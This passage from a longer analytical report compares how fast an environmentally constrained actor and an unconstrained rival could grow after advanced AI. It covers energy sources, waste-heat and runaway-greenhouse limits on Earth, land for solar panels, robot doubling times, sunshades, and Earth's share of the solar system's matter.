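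However, these limits compare the world's oil with the whole world's capital. Oil is a much weaker limit on a small, fast-growing actor, which could double more times before running out. If each actor starts with half of the world's capital and the unconstrained one obtains all the remaining oil, it can grow about sevenfold, for a lead of 2.3 to 1. If each starts with 1%, the unconstrained actor could grow 300-fold in just over seven years and lead by about 12 to 1, though this ignores the oil everybody else burns in the meantime.

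The unconstrained actor would eventually choose to abandon expensive oil and gas. If their extraction costs rise tenfold, the fossil economy grows at 0.41 a year, which is slower than the solar economy. Nuclear power allows faster growth than fossil fuels once extraction costs reach about seven times today's level, based on interpolation between Binder's figures. The unconstrained actor could then switch to nuclear too, and its growth advantage would disappear.

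#### Gas and coal

Natural gas would last longer than oil. People have used only 16% of the recoverable supply, and Binder thinks shortages would start to constrain the economy when it reached eight to ten times its current size. At a continuous growth rate of 0.79 a year, the economy would still reach that size in less than three years.

Coal could sustain the fossil advantage much longer. Binder calls it geologically unconstrained, with more than 10,000 billion tonnes recoverable and about 400 billion mined so far. He estimates that as the best seams ran out, each tonne would take 2.5 times as much equipment to mine in an economy five times today's size, and four times as much in one ten times today's size. But coal mining is such a small part of the economy that even a tenfold increase in its equipment lowers the growth rate only from 0.79 to 0.75.

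That last figure assumes that the economy uses coal in the same proportion as today. An economy that replaced its oil and gas with coal would mine far more coal and need plants to turn some of it into liquid fuel. A commenter on Binder's work pointed out that companies already do this commercially. Binder replied that his limit on oil applies only to today's production methods and that plenty of substitutes exist. He has not estimated how fast a coal economy could grow. If it grew at a rate of 0.70, its lead over the solar economy would widen by 28% a year, and no geological shortage would stop it.

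Binder expects burning coal on this scale to be catastrophic for the climate. A constrained actor could burn some fossil fuel during a short build-up, since the damage depends on the total amount burned, but it could not fuel many doublings with coal as its rival could. The five-year lead of 5.5 to 1 is therefore plausible only if coal can replace oil and gas in most of their current uses.

#### Metals

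Shortages of metal should matter much less. Miners have to dig up roughly twice as much rock when the ore is half as rich, and the average grade of copper ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to about 0.5% today. Binder estimates that copper mines would need twice as much equipment per tonne if the economy grew to five times today's size, and 3.3 times as much if it grew to ten times. Iron and aluminium are so abundant that their costs would rise by at most 40%. Altogether, he expects metal depletion to lower growth by about 0.02 a year over the first several doublings, and by less if manufacturers use substitutes such as aluminium wiring.

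An unconstrained actor could mine places that its rival leaves alone. The Clarion-Clipperton Zone, on the Pacific floor, holds about 270 million tonnes of nickel, roughly double the reserves on land. Nobody has mined it commercially, and Binder says the obstacle is regulation. But even if mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc took five times as much equipment as today, growth would fall by less than one percentage point. Access to the seabed would therefore add very little to growth compared with access to fossil fuels.

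### Why the gap widens without offices

In Part 4 of the series, Binder reports a larger gap, with growth of 1.15 a year on current technology and 0.48 in an electrified economy that runs on solar panels. If both economies start at the same size, the one on current technology is about 28 times as large after five years. If its fossil advantage lasts only until it has grown fourfold, it is 2.2 times as large, compared with 1.8 times on the earlier figures.

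Binder's main change was to remove capital that exists only to serve human workers, most of it offices and commercial buildings. With less to build, the fossil economy grows almost 50% faster than before. The solar economy gains much less because energy limits its growth. He calculates that today's power sector needs about a month to produce enough output to replace itself, counting everything its suppliers use, while a solar power sector needs 1.57 years. An economy can't grow faster than its slowest essential sector can reproduce, so the solar economy can grow at most 1/1.57, or 0.64, a year, and removing offices doesn't change that limit.

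The two solar figures are not directly comparable. The earlier 0.45 includes four hours of batteries, while Binder describes the later version only as utility-scale solar panels. Without batteries, the solar figure in his first model was 0.68 a year at 2030 costs, and removing offices should have raised it. The later calculation must therefore include some other assumption less favourable to solar power or electrification, so better-designed industry doesn't explain all of the difference between 0.34 and 0.67.

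It still matters which parts of the economy improve first. If AI systems make factories more efficient before they make clean energy cheaper, the penalty for giving up fossil fuels could grow as technology advances.

### Solar power built to last a year

All the fossil growth rates above assume frozen technology. Binder automates labour but otherwise keeps the production methods in the 2017 tables, and his transition model does the same. The solar and nuclear rates for 2030 allow only for projected cost reductions. Part 3 of the series, where he first removes the offices, goes a little further by allowing methods that some US industry has used since 1947, and reaches growth of 1 to 2 a year. Binder doesn't expect technology to stay frozen for long, because AI minds would vastly outnumber human ones within a few doublings.

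Part 4 drops the assumption for energy. Binder asks how quickly a solar power system could reproduce itself after decades of engineering progress, and measures this by energy payback time, the time a system takes to generate the energy used to build it. If payback takes T years, an economy that depends on that system can't grow faster than 1/T a year, even if nothing else limits its growth.

Today's solar panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, but most of their material protects them from decades of weather. In an economy that doubles every few months, a panel needs to last only long enough to help build its replacements. Each part of Binder's design has to last one year. The panel is a thin plastic film, about 100 grams per square metre, that robots would unroll across the ground and staple down. Two layers of perovskite, a light-absorbing crystal, convert about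 25% of the sunlight into electricity. Iron-air batteries, which store energy by turning rust into iron, supply power at night.

A system with storage and 1,000 km of transmission lines takes 0.90 megajoules to build for every watt it delivers on average. One watt supplies 86,400 joules a day, so the system takes about 10.4 days to deliver as much energy as was used to build it. Most of that energy goes into the transmission lines and other electrical equipment, and only about a sixth goes into the panels. A system without storage or long-distance transmission takes 1.7 days.

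Factories also take energy to build, and a fast-growing economy has less time to spread that energy over their output. Binder calculates that this adds 154g days to the payback time, where g is now the growth rate per day. The fastest possible growth therefore satisfies

g × (10.4 + 154g) = 1

which gives 0.054 a day, or a doubling time of 13 days. Allowing for the time it takes to process materials and build the factories raises this to about 16 days. With factories as heavy as today's, and leaving out those delays, the doubling time would be 32 days.

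These are limits on how fast the energy system could grow, and Binder doesn't claim that the whole economy could keep up. He thinks mining and smelting probably could, but that robots and chips might not. The design also depends on technologies that nobody has deployed at scale. For example, one of the battery catalysts has worked for only a few hundred hours and would need to last a year. Binder developed the design with the AI model Claude, which also estimated the sizes and build times of the factories, and he warns against taking the precise numbers too seriously. But his conclusion doesn't depend on them. Even if payback took five times as long, it would still be under two months, compared with 1.57 years for the solar sector in his current-technology model.

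### Does the penalty disappear?

Cheap solar power on this scale would remove most of the penalty found in the frozen-technology models. Binder calculates that with completely free energy, his office-free economy would grow at a rate of about 1.5 a year, limited by machine tools, steel and other equipment, compared with 1.15 using today's fossil fuels. A constrained actor whose solar panels recouped what went into making them within days would have nearly free energy, and could probably outgrow an economy that used today's fossil technology.

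An unconstrained actor could use the same solar panels, and would if they were faster than burning coal. It would then keep an advantage only if some future fossil fuel system were faster still. Binder thinks solar, fossil and nuclear power could all reach payback times of days to weeks at the physical limit. He sets fossil fuels aside because of their limited supply and carbon emissions, but the emissions would not deter an unconstrained actor.

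If the rest of the economy could also double in weeks, energy could become the bottleneck again, and a small difference between power sources would matter more. If clean energy made growth only 10% slower, the constrained actor would be half its rival's size after the rival had doubled ten times. At 16 days per doubling, this would take less than six months.

The constrained actor probably loses the most ground in the first few doublings, before good solar designs are ready. If the fossil advantage lasts for two of the unconstrained actor's doublings, that actor's lead is 1.8 to 1. If it lasts for four, the lead is 3.3 to 1. Better technology would stop this lead from growing but wouldn't reverse it, so an actor that wanted to protect the climate would benefit greatly from developing solar power that is quick to build early on.

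#### Land and waste

Solar panels also harm the environment, and a constrained actor would have to bear more of that harm. Binder's panels deliver about 40 watts per square metre in a sunny place. Supplying 100 terawatts, five to six times the world's current power use, would take about 2.5 million square kilometres of panels, or 1.7% of the world's land. Covering all the land with panels would supply about 6,000 terawatts.

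An actor that stopped at 100 terawatts would have one-sixtieth the power of a rival that covered every continent with solar panels. If both started from today's 18 terawatts and doubled every 16 days, the first would reach its limit in 40 days, while the rival could keep expanding for another three months. Fast solar growth could therefore make speed less important and access to land more important, at least until waste heat or shortages of materials stopped the expansion.

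At 100 terawatts, short-lived panels would also produce about 250 million tonnes of worn-out film every year, containing around 6 million tonnes of lead. The unconstrained actor could leave it on the ground, but the constrained actor would have to collect it. Moving the film 1,000 km by rail takes less than 1% of the energy used to make it, so transport would not be the main expense. Recycling it safely could cost much more, and Binder's design doesn't include this.

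### Chips, batteries and buyers

One commenter on Binder's work suspected that advanced computer chips would be the main obstacle to doubling physical capital every year. Binder, posting as djbinder, answered that chips make up a small part of the capital in an economy designed to grow quickly, and that a larger chip industry could compensate for long delivery times. He added that he hadn't investigated the question in detail and that his industry categories might hide a bottleneck. The commenter was not persuaded, and suggested that chips might become the limit after the fourth doubling even if they weren't at first.

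Some evidence supports the commenter's view. According to *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, the Dutch company ASML makes only about 65 of its most advanced lithography machines a year, and each takes seven to nine months to assemble and install. In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt concluded that shortages of skilled people would limit the growth of chip manufacturing over the next decade, though they thought a significant expansion was plausible. Full automation would relieve that shortage, but it wouldn't by itself speed up lens grinding.

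A chip bottleneck would help the constrained actor keep up. If chips limited both economies' growth to 0.40 a year, solar power and batteries could support that rate as well as fossil fuels. The fossil economy would spend less on energy, but it couldn't use the savings to grow faster. The same is true of any other bottleneck that affects both actors equally.

A commenter argued that four hours of storage is not nearly enough to make solar power reliable, and Binder agreed, adding that batteries can be expensive. In his model, adding four hours of batteries lowers growth on solar power from 0.68 to 0.45. Storage for a whole night would lower it further, so 0.45 is probably too high for an economy that relies on solar alone. Nuclear power doesn't have this problem, so its growth figure of 0.50 may be the better guide to what a constrained actor could achieve with near-term technology.

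Another reader asked who would buy everything if people stayed in control and output kept doubling. A commenter replied that states might pour unlimited resources into an arms race, or into remaking the world to fit an ideology. Binder points to ordinary consumption, estimating that raising everyone to a wealthy American's living standard would take more than ten times today's physical output. On that estimate, demand would last for at least three doublings, long enough for the gap between clean and dirty energy to matter.

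### Economists' doubts

Most economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to growth. A common definition of explosive growth, given on the podcast Hear This Idea (2024), is about 30% a year, or about ten times the rate of today's leading economies. Even Binder's solar economy would easily exceed this, growing 57% a year (a continuous rate of 0.45).

Binder thinks economists reach lower figures mainly because they assume that AI will not be able to replace human workers. In response to other objections, he argues that his estimate doesn't require new ideas, which may be getting harder to find, and that factories can still build factories even if human services such as babysitting become relatively expensive. He adds that if machines can't do one task in twenty, the people who did the other nineteen can switch to it, and production can grow twentyfold before it runs short of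 workers.

This last answer is less reassuring than it looks, because it requires people to move easily into the remaining jobs, which might need rare skills, and because the model may omit other bottlenecks. The economist Phil Trammell says in Epoch AI's *Economics of AI* that discovering such a bottleneck can change a forecast in either direction. Growth might slow when it reaches the bottleneck, or removing the bottleneck might allow more growth than anyone expected.

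Vasco Grilo, who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Moorhouse's 2026 interview with Binder, thinks Binder has shown that an industrial explosion is possible but has said very little about how likely it is. The criticism is fair. A Von Neumann growth rate is a maximum, and real economies grow more slowly because people consume some of the output and make mistakes. If growth stays near 3% a year, the growth rates of clean and dirty economies can't differ by 34 percentage points, and the cost of environmental care will be closer to the few per cent of output that economists have measured.

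## How much heat a habitable Earth can shed

An economy that keeps doubling on Earth will eventually overheat the planet, because the energy it uses turns into heat and Earth can lose heat only by radiating it to space. World energy use is about 20 terawatts (TW), or 0.04 watts per square metre of Earth's surface. The greenhouse gases that people have added trap about 2.7 watts per square metre, so the heat from energy use adds little warming yet. After six more doublings of energy use, that heat would warm the planet about as much as those gases do now.

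### Why using energy warms the planet

A typical power station that burns fuel turns less than half of the fuel's energy into electricity and releases the rest as warm water or air. A motor or computer chip then turns the electricity into heat too, through friction and electrical resistance. Small exceptions include the energy stored in refined metal. A more efficient motor does more work with each unit of energy, but that unit still ends up as heat.

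Using coal, oil, gas, uranium or fusion fuel releases energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel. This adds to the heat Earth receives from the Sun, and the surface warms until it radiates the extra heat away. Nuclear power has this effect even though it avoids carbon dioxide emissions.

Solar power is different because the sunlight was arriving anyway, which is why Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, call it "thermodynamically safe". This is nearly right, but solar panels are darker than most ground, so they absorb light that would have been reflected into space. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculated that each unit of sunlight the panels capture adds (A − P)/(1 − P) units of heat, where A is the share of sunlight the ground reflects and P is the share the panels reflect. With perfectly black panels and Earth's average reflectivity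 of 0.3, that is 0.3 units.

Their formula treats all the captured light as useful power. For panels that turn a quarter of it into electricity, the extra heat is 1.2 units per unit of electricity. This is probably too high, because clouds do much of Earth's reflecting and panels on the ground don't darken them. Goldblatt and Watson (2012), in *The Runaway Greenhouse*, report that making all land as dark as the ocean would add 5 watts of heat per square metre, averaged over the globe. Binder's thin-film panels would supply about 6,000 TW from the same land, so they would add 0.4 units of heat per unit of electricity, compared with about three for a nuclear plant.

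### Balbi and Lingam's model

Balbi and Lingam wanted to know how long any technological civilisation could keep growing on an Earth-like planet. Their model balances the heat entering the surface against the heat leaving it:

S(1 − A)/4 + Q = τσT⁴

S is the strength of sunlight, 1,360 watts per square metre, and dividing by four averages it over the whole globe. Q is the waste heat per square metre, T is the surface temperature in kelvin, σ is a physical constant, and τ accounts for the greenhouse effect. Without waste heat, the left side is about 238 watts per square metre.

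One study uses two danger points. One is 6 °C of warming, which a set of ecological simulations suggests could collapse global biodiversity. The other is 42 °C, roughly where the upper atmosphere becomes so moist that the planet starts losing its water to space. The study estimates that an Earth-like planet would lose its habitability within about 1,000 years if energy use started at Earth's 1800 level and grew about 1% a year.

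The time to reach a limit depends on the logarithm of the remaining room:

t = ln(Q_limit/Q_now)/ln(1 + a)

where a is the yearly growth rate. In their model, 6 °C of warming takes about 20 watts per square metre, or 520 times today's waste heat. Starting from today, growth of 1% a year would get there in about 630 years. For an economy that doubles every year, a is 1 and the answer is nine years. The 42 °C point would follow three years later. At the 16-day doubling time that Binder calculated for a future solar energy system, it would take under five months to reach the first point and just over six to reach the second, if the power came from a source that added as much heat as today's fuels.

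Some of the model's assumptions matter much less than others. The model assumes steady 1% growth, a rate that *Kardashev's Conundrum* (2026) calls falsified on statistical grounds, but a different growth history changes only when a civilisation reaches the limit. Balbi and Lingam also assume that all energy becomes waste heat. If only a tenth did, an economy doubling every year would reach the limit just over three years later.

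A bigger problem is that τ stays fixed as the planet warms, but warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. Balbi and Lingam acknowledge that they probably underestimate the warming. In their formula, one degree of warming takes about 3.3 watts per square metre. Doubling carbon dioxide traps about 3.7 watts per square metre, and Goldblatt and Watson give 3 °C as the typical resulting warming in climate models, which works out to about 1.2 watts per square metre per degree.

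### The ceiling for a constrained actor

Suppose the constrained actor accepts 3 °C of warming, which would already do serious harm. Earth sheds an extra 1.2 watts per square metre for each degree it warms, so the actor can release 3.6 watts per square metre. Over Earth's surface of 510 trillion square metres, that comes to about 1,840 terawatts. This is about 90 times today's energy use, or 6.5 doublings.

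The climate's sensitivity to heat is uncertain. Goldblatt and Watson give a likely range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C for a doubling of carbon dioxide, which puts the ceiling between 1,260 and 3,800 TW. The higher figure is only 1.6 doublings above the lower one. Accepting 6 °C of warming instead of 3 °C would double the ceiling.

The 1,840 TW ceiling also applies only if waste heat is the only thing warming the planet. If greenhouse gases keep trapping 2.7 watts per square metre and their warming counts towards the same 3 °C, only 0.9 watts per square metre is left for waste heat. The ceiling then falls to about 460 TW, or 23 times today's energy use. A constrained actor planning to grow this much would therefore have an industrial reason to remove carbon dioxide from the air.

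The ceiling is also an average. If all the machines stood on 1% of the land, they would release more than 1,200 watts per square metre there, about five times the sunlight that an average square metre of Earth absorbs. The actor would have to spread its industry out or carry the heat away, perhaps with seawater.

### How much more a hot Earth could shed

An unconstrained actor might let the surface reach 400 K, or 127 °C. A bare surface at that temperature radiates σT⁴, which is about 1,450 watts per square metre. Sunlight supplies 240 of those watts, leaving 1,210 for machines, or about 620,000 TW over the whole planet. This is 340 times the constrained actor's ceiling, or 8.4 doublings. The unconstrained actor could therefore keep growing after the constrained actor had stopped, for more than eight years if it doubled every year, or about four and a half months if it doubled every 16 days.

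This would be the largest capacity advantage available on Earth, but the calculation assumes a planet with no greenhouse gases and no water. Goldblatt and Watson explain that on a planet with oceans, heating the surface adds water vapour to the air. Eventually the air holds so much vapour that heat can escape to space only from high in the atmosphere. The temperature there depends on how water vapour condenses, and no longer on the surface temperature, so heating the surface further adds more vapour below but doesn't increase the heat that escapes.

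Goldblatt and Watson put this limit at around 300 watts per square metre. Kane and Miles (2026) use 295 in *The Tidal Venus Phenomenon*. *Absence of a Runaway Greenhouse Limit on Lava Planets* (2025) describes two models of pure steam atmospheres, which give 276 and 293. Kane and Miles study planets heated from inside by the pull of their stars, and they add this internal heat to the sunlight when checking whether a planet has passed the limit. Heat from reactors would count toward the limit in the same way.

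If the limit is 295 watts per square metre, a wet Earth can shed only 55 more than it does now. That is about 28,000 TW, or 15 times the constrained actor's ceiling. Past that limit, the planet enters a runaway greenhouse. The oceans evaporate, and the surface heats up to about 1,400 K, where it radiates at wavelengths that pass through steam. Electronics would not survive that heat, so even an actor with no interest in living things would want to stay below the limit.

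| Limit on added heat | Heat (TW) | Multiple of today's energy use | Time from now, doubling yearly | Time from now, doubling every 16 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 °C of warming | 1,840 | 92 | 6.5 years | 104 days |
| Runaway greenhouse on a wet Earth | 28,000 | 1,400 | 10.5 years | 167 days |
| Bare, dry surface at 400 K | 620,000 | 31,000 | 15 years | 239 days |

The middle figure could be very wrong. Goldblatt and Watson stress that scientists understand hot, steamy atmospheres poorly, and that patches of dry air let extra heat escape from the tropics today. Clouds could raise or lower the limit.

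Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, similarly calculated that energy use growing at 15% a year would bring Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in 67 years. They took the 15% from the recent growth of AI's electricity demand and applied it to all energy use, although AI used only 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. Their result implies that Earth could shed about 440,000 TW before boiling, far above the limit for a wet planet. Using the wet-planet limit instead shortens the 67 years only to 48, because energy use growing at that rate increases 16-fold in less than two decades. *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a post on DSHR's Blog, adds that Earth would become uninhabitable for people long before its surface boiled. At the same growth rate, it would warm by 3 °C in about 30 years.

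#### Using the ocean as a heat store

Removing Earth's water would not be a practical way for an unconstrained actor to get past 28,000 TW. Lifting the oceans out of Earth's gravity would take the entire output of a 620,000 TW economy for more than 4,000 years.

But the ocean would take a long time to heat. Warming all of Earth's seawater by 100 °C would absorb 620,000 TW for about 30 years. An economy that doubled every year would have warmed the ocean by only about 5 °C by the time it reached that power, provided it could spread the heat evenly. If each cubic metre of water were heated by 50 °C, the pumps would have to move about 2,500 times the flow of all the world's rivers. So the 340-fold advantage might last a few decades, which could be long enough to win a race.

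The constrained actor could also store heat in the ocean. Warming the whole ocean by half a degree would let it run at twice its ceiling for about 50 years, though this would raise sea level and do some harm to deep-sea life.

A hot Earth also makes engines less efficient, because the work an engine can do depends on the temperature difference between its heat source and its surroundings. With a heat source at 600 K, the theoretical maximum efficiency falls from 52% in today's climate to 33% at 400 K. Measured in useful work, the 340-fold advantage would shrink to about 220-fold.

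#### What could power it

Sunlight can't heat the surface this much, since Earth intercepts only about 174,000 TW. The actor would need another source of energy, and most would run out quickly. The world's coal, oil, gas and uranium resources, as listed by Nachtrieb and Smith, would together power a 620,000 TW economy for 12 days. They would last about nine months at 28,000 TW and 11 years at the constrained actor's ceiling.

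Deuterium, the heavy hydrogen in seawater, could supply 620,000 TW for about 800,000 years if somebody could fuse it. Nobody has yet built a commercial fusion plant, and most current projects plan to use a mixture of deuterium and tritium, which is easier to fuse than deuterium alone. The uranium dissolved in seawater might last about 20 years at that rate if all of it were fissioned, but each tonne of water contains only about three milligrams. An unconstrained actor without fusion therefore gains much less from tolerating heat. Covering the whole globe with Binder's panels would give it about 20,000 TW.

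### Two actors under one ceiling

These ratios compare two separate planets. Two actors on Earth share one atmosphere, so one actor's restraint doesn't keep the planet cool if the other ignores environmental constraints.

Suppose each actor starts with half of today's energy use and doubles it every year. After six and a half years they each use 920 TW, and together they reach the ceiling. The constrained actor stops growing. One year later its rival uses 1,840 TW, the total is 2,760 TW, and Earth is on course for 4.5 °C of warming. After another year it is on course for 7.5 °C. The constrained actor would be in danger of losing its home when its rival was only two to four times its size, far short of a 340-fold advantage.

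This leaves it little time to bargain with its rival or stop the rival by force, and ocean temperatures would give little warning. At 1,840 TW, waste heat would at first warm the top 70 metres of the ocean by only about half a degree a year. An economy that doubled every 16 days could reach four times the ceiling before that layer warmed by 0.2 °C. Inspectors would do better to measure power use directly or look for the heat with satellites.

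Waste heat stops when the machines stop, whereas carbon dioxide goes on trapping heat for centuries. If the actors exceeded the ceiling for a few months and then switched the machines off, they might still avoid most of the damage.

### Land as the second limit

A constrained actor that runs on solar power will probably run out of land before it overheats the planet. Farms cover roughly a third of Earth's land, forests more than a quarter, and ice about a tenth. An actor that left these alone would have to build mainly on the roughly one-fifth that is barren, most of it desert.

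Nobody has established how much of this land panels could safely cover. If they could cover half of it, which is a tenth of all land and about the area of the world's cropland, Binder's panels would deliver about 600 TW, 30 times today's energy use. Darkening that area would add somewhere between 240 and 720 TW of heat, well within the 3 °C ceiling. Because deserts are bright, the true figure could be near the top of that range or above it. Nuclear plants could then use the remaining heat allowance to supply another 370 to 530 TW of electricity. In total, the constrained actor could have about 1,000 TW of electricity without leaving Earth.

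The local effects are harder to judge. Balbi and Lingam cite some studies in which solar farms warm their surroundings and others in which solar farms cool them, and warn against extrapolating to very large areas. Covering a desert with panels might also change its winds and rainfall, and those changes could reach distant farmland.

Floating solar panels would ease the shortage of land. Seawater is nearly as dark as a panel, so they would add very little heat. Each 1% of the ocean's surface they covered would supply about 145 TW, but they would shade the plankton underneath.

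An unconstrained actor wouldn't lose much energy by replacing plants with solar panels. The world's plants store energy at a rate of about 130 TW, according to *An Information-Thermodynamic Accounting Framework for Planetary Biosphere Productivity* (2025). That averages about 0.25 watts per square metre of Earth's surface, compared with 40 for Binder's panels. Covering all the land with panels would give the unconstrained actor 6,000 TW, ten times what the constrained actor gets by covering a tenth of the land.

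Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) puts the potential of solar power on Earth far higher, at around 3,000 times today's energy capture. That would be about 60,000 TW, a third of all the sunlight that reaches the planet. At 40 watts per square metre, panels covering every continent and ocean would supply only a third of that power, so the estimate requires much better panels and an actor willing to live without plants.

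### How fast robots would be multiplying near the limit

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) estimate how quickly robots could reproduce by the time they reached Earth's carrying capacity. They assume that robots use 5% of the sunlight hitting Earth, or 10,000 TW, and that each robot needs 100 watts, like a human body. That would be enough to power 100 trillion robots. People have built fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots so far, so the number would have to grow a billionfold to reach that capacity.

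In many industries, costs fall by a steady proportion each time production doubles. Davidson and Hadshar assume that robots would start out doubling in about a year, and that every thousandfold increase in production would make doubling ten times faster. A billionfold increase would then make it a thousand times faster, so robots would double in about nine hours. On their cautious assumption, where a tenfold gain in speed takes a 100,000-fold increase in production, the same billionfold increase would bring the doubling time to about six days. On their most aggressive assumption, it would be less than a second, a result that mostly shows how far the method extrapolates beyond any data.

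They warn that factories and other equipment might improve more slowly than robots, which could change the answer a lot. Industry as a whole has had centuries to improve and already uses a large part of the world's 20 TW, so it can't grow a billionfold on this planet. On the middle assumption, the 500-fold increase from 20 TW to 10,000 TW makes doubling about eight times faster, so a doubling time of one year falls only to six or seven weeks.

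Their carrying capacity is also too high for a constrained actor. At 40 watts per square metre, 10,000 TW of solar power would need half of Earth's surface. With 600 TW, the constrained actor could run at most 6 trillion robots, and only if it used all of the power for them. Because it would have built fewer robots, it would also have learned less. The same method gives it a doubling time of about ten days instead of six on the cautious assumption, or about four months instead of six or seven weeks if industry as a whole sets the pace. The constrained actor could close some of this gap by copying its rival's designs.

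On any of these figures except perhaps the last, an economy would reach the limit abruptly. It would still be using only half of its capacity one doubling earlier, so it could go from having plenty of room to having none within weeks.

### Raising the ceiling

Sunlight supplies most of Earth's heat, so a constrained actor could let its machines release more heat by reflecting more sunlight. Raising Earth's reflectivity from 0.30 to 0.31 would reflect an additional 3.4 watts per square metre, nearly as much as the whole 3 °C allowance. Brighter clouds, pale roofs or reflective particles in the stratosphere could all contribute to this increase. The particles fall out within a year or two, so the actor would have to keep replacing them, and they could change rainfall.

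A shade in space would last longer. Goldblatt and Watson describe a design by the astronomer Roger Angel, in which millions of small spacecraft between Earth and the Sun block 1.8% of sunlight. They equate this with about 6 watts per square metre, but Earth already reflects 30% of sunlight, so heating would fall by about 4.3 watts per square metre. That would allow another 2,200 TW of heat, which more than doubles the ceiling. An economy that doubles every year would grow from the old ceiling to the new one in about 14 months.

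Both measures together would raise the constrained actor's ceiling to about 5,800 TW. If the unconstrained actor also used them, its limit on a wet Earth would rise from 28,000 to 32,000 TW. Its advantage would fall from 15-fold to between 5- and 6-fold, because a similar increase in both limits is proportionally larger for the constrained actor.

The main danger is that the actor would come to depend on the shade. Angel's spacecraft would probably last only a few decades each. If the shade failed while the machines whose heat it offset kept running, Earth would warm by about 3.6 °C over the following years. The actor could prevent this by shutting down industry, but it might be reluctant to do so during a race, and a rival would know to attack the shade. Dimming the Sun would also slightly reduce the output of farms and solar panels.

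Much larger shades are possible in principle. About half of the energy in sunlight is infrared, which plants don't use for growth. A filter that blocked only the infrared might make room for about 60,000 TW of heat from machines while leaving the light that crops need. The filter would have to be as wide as Earth, and the machines would have to replace the missing warmth evenly enough to sustain the weather. An actor that could build such a filter could probably also move its industry off the planet.

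The other option is to get more computation from each watt. Forethought estimates that computer chips could become roughly a million times more energy-efficient before they reach a basic physical limit, so computation could keep growing even under a fixed limit on heat. However, the unconstrained actor could use the same chips and would still have more power to run them.

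## The solar system with Earth set aside

Industry in space could draw on far more power than industry on Earth. The Sun gives off about 380 trillion terawatts (TW), and Earth catches only 174,000 of them. Earth's share is the area of its disc divided by the area of a sphere around the Sun at Earth's distance:

πr²/(4πd²) = (6.37 × 10^6)²/(4 × (1.496 × 10^11)²) = 4.5 × 10^-10

where r is Earth's radius and d is its distance from the Sun, both in metres.

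Forethought estimates that energy capture on Earth could reach at most 3,000 times today's level, and that solar power in space could increase it another billionfold. That comes to 60 trillion TW, or about a sixth of the Sun's output, which is reasonable for solar cells because they waste most of the light that hits them.

If sunlight is the scarce resource, a constrained actor that builds in space and leaves Earth alone gives up less than a billionth of what its rival can reach. People who think an actor loses almost nothing by sparing Earth usually have this fraction in mind. But Earth also contains a lot of matter, and a large industry in space would send heat to Earth.

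### Earth's share of the matter

Earth's share of the solar system's matter depends on which matter is useful. Earth makes up 0.22% of the mass of the eight planets but 51% of the mass of the four rocky ones, based on the figures in NASA's *Planetary Fact Sheet*. The shares differ mainly because Jupiter and Saturn contain so much hydrogen and helium, which can't be made into solar panels.

Moons and asteroids add little to the total rocky mass. Earth's Moon and the six other large moons together have about a tenth of Earth's mass, and the outer ones are partly ice. *Did WISE detect Dyson Spheres/Structures around Gaia-2MASS-selected stars?* (2024) equates 5% of Earth's mass with about 150 asteroid belts, so the main belt has about 0.03% of Earth's mass.

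The giant planets contain much more, probably 60 to 100 Earth masses of material heavier than helium, though models of Jupiter's interior differ widely. Much of that material is water, methane and ammonia. If a third of the total is rock and metal, Earth has 3 to 5% of the rock and metal in the planets.

| What counts as usable | Earth's share |
|---|---|
| The four rocky planets | 51% |
| Rocky planets, moons and asteroids | 48% |
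| The same, plus heavy elements in the giant planets | 1 to 1.6% |
| All matter in the planets | 0.22% |
| All matter in the planets and the Sun | 0.0003% |

To use a planet's matter in space, an actor first has to lift it out of the planet's gravity. Lifting a kilogram off the surface takes v²/2 joules, where v is the planet's escape velocity in metres per second. Taking apart a whole planet needs less energy per kilogram, about 0.3v², because gravity weakens as the planet shrinks.

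| Body | Mass (Earth = 1) | Energy to lift 1 kg off the surface (megajoules) | Time for the Sun's full output to supply the energy to take it apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 0.012 | 2.9 | 5 minutes |
| Mercury | 0.055 | 9 | 80 minutes |
| Mars | 0.11 | 12.5 | 3.5 hours |
| Venus | 0.82 | 54 | 5 days |
| Earth | 1 | 63 | 7 days |
| Uranus | 14.5 | 230 | 1 year |
| Neptune | 17 | 280 | 1.4 years |
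| Saturn | 95 | 630 | 18 years |
| Jupiter | 318 | 1,770 | 170 years |

The last column assumes each planet has uniform density, which makes the times somewhat too short. The physicist Freeman Dyson gave a larger round figure for Jupiter in *Search for artificial stellar sources of infrared radiation* (1960). He estimated that taking the planet apart and rearranging it would need as much energy as the Sun radiates in 800 years.

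Lifting rock off Earth takes more energy per kilogram than lifting it off any other rocky body, and 22 times as much as lifting it off the Moon. An unconstrained actor would start with factories on Earth and might launch its first machines from there, but it would have good reason to get most of its material elsewhere. Uranus and Neptune could eventually supply about 25 Earth masses of heavy elements, if there were a way to mine planets with no solid surface.

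The Sun contains far more mass than the planets do. In *On Eating the Sun*, Jessica Taylor calls it the most "nutritious" thing reasonably close, because the theoretical limit on a computer's speed depends on the computer's mass-energy. However, the Sun's escape velocity is 618 km/s, according to *Planetary Fact Sheets*. Lifting one Earth mass of gas off the Sun would take the Sun's entire energy output for 94 years, and only about 1.4% of that gas would be heavier than helium.

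### Does anyone need Earth's matter?

Capturing the Sun's light takes surprisingly little material. The usual design is a Dyson swarm, a very large number of collectors orbiting the Sun. The astronomer Jason Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, notes that a shell one centimetre thick at Earth's distance from the Sun would need roughly an Earth mass of material. Collectors could be far thinner. Binder's plastic solar film weighs 100 grams per square metre, so a shell of it at the same distance would have less than a tenth of Mercury's mass. However, the film would have to survive in space, and Binder did not design it to do so.

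A swarm closer to the Sun needs even less material, because its area shrinks with the square of its distance from the Sun. At a tenth of Earth's distance, a swarm weighing 100 grams per square metre would have about a seventh of the asteroid belt's mass. Plastic would not survive there, because a complete swarm would reach about 970 °C, but metal collectors ten times as heavy would still use less than 1% of Mercury's mass.

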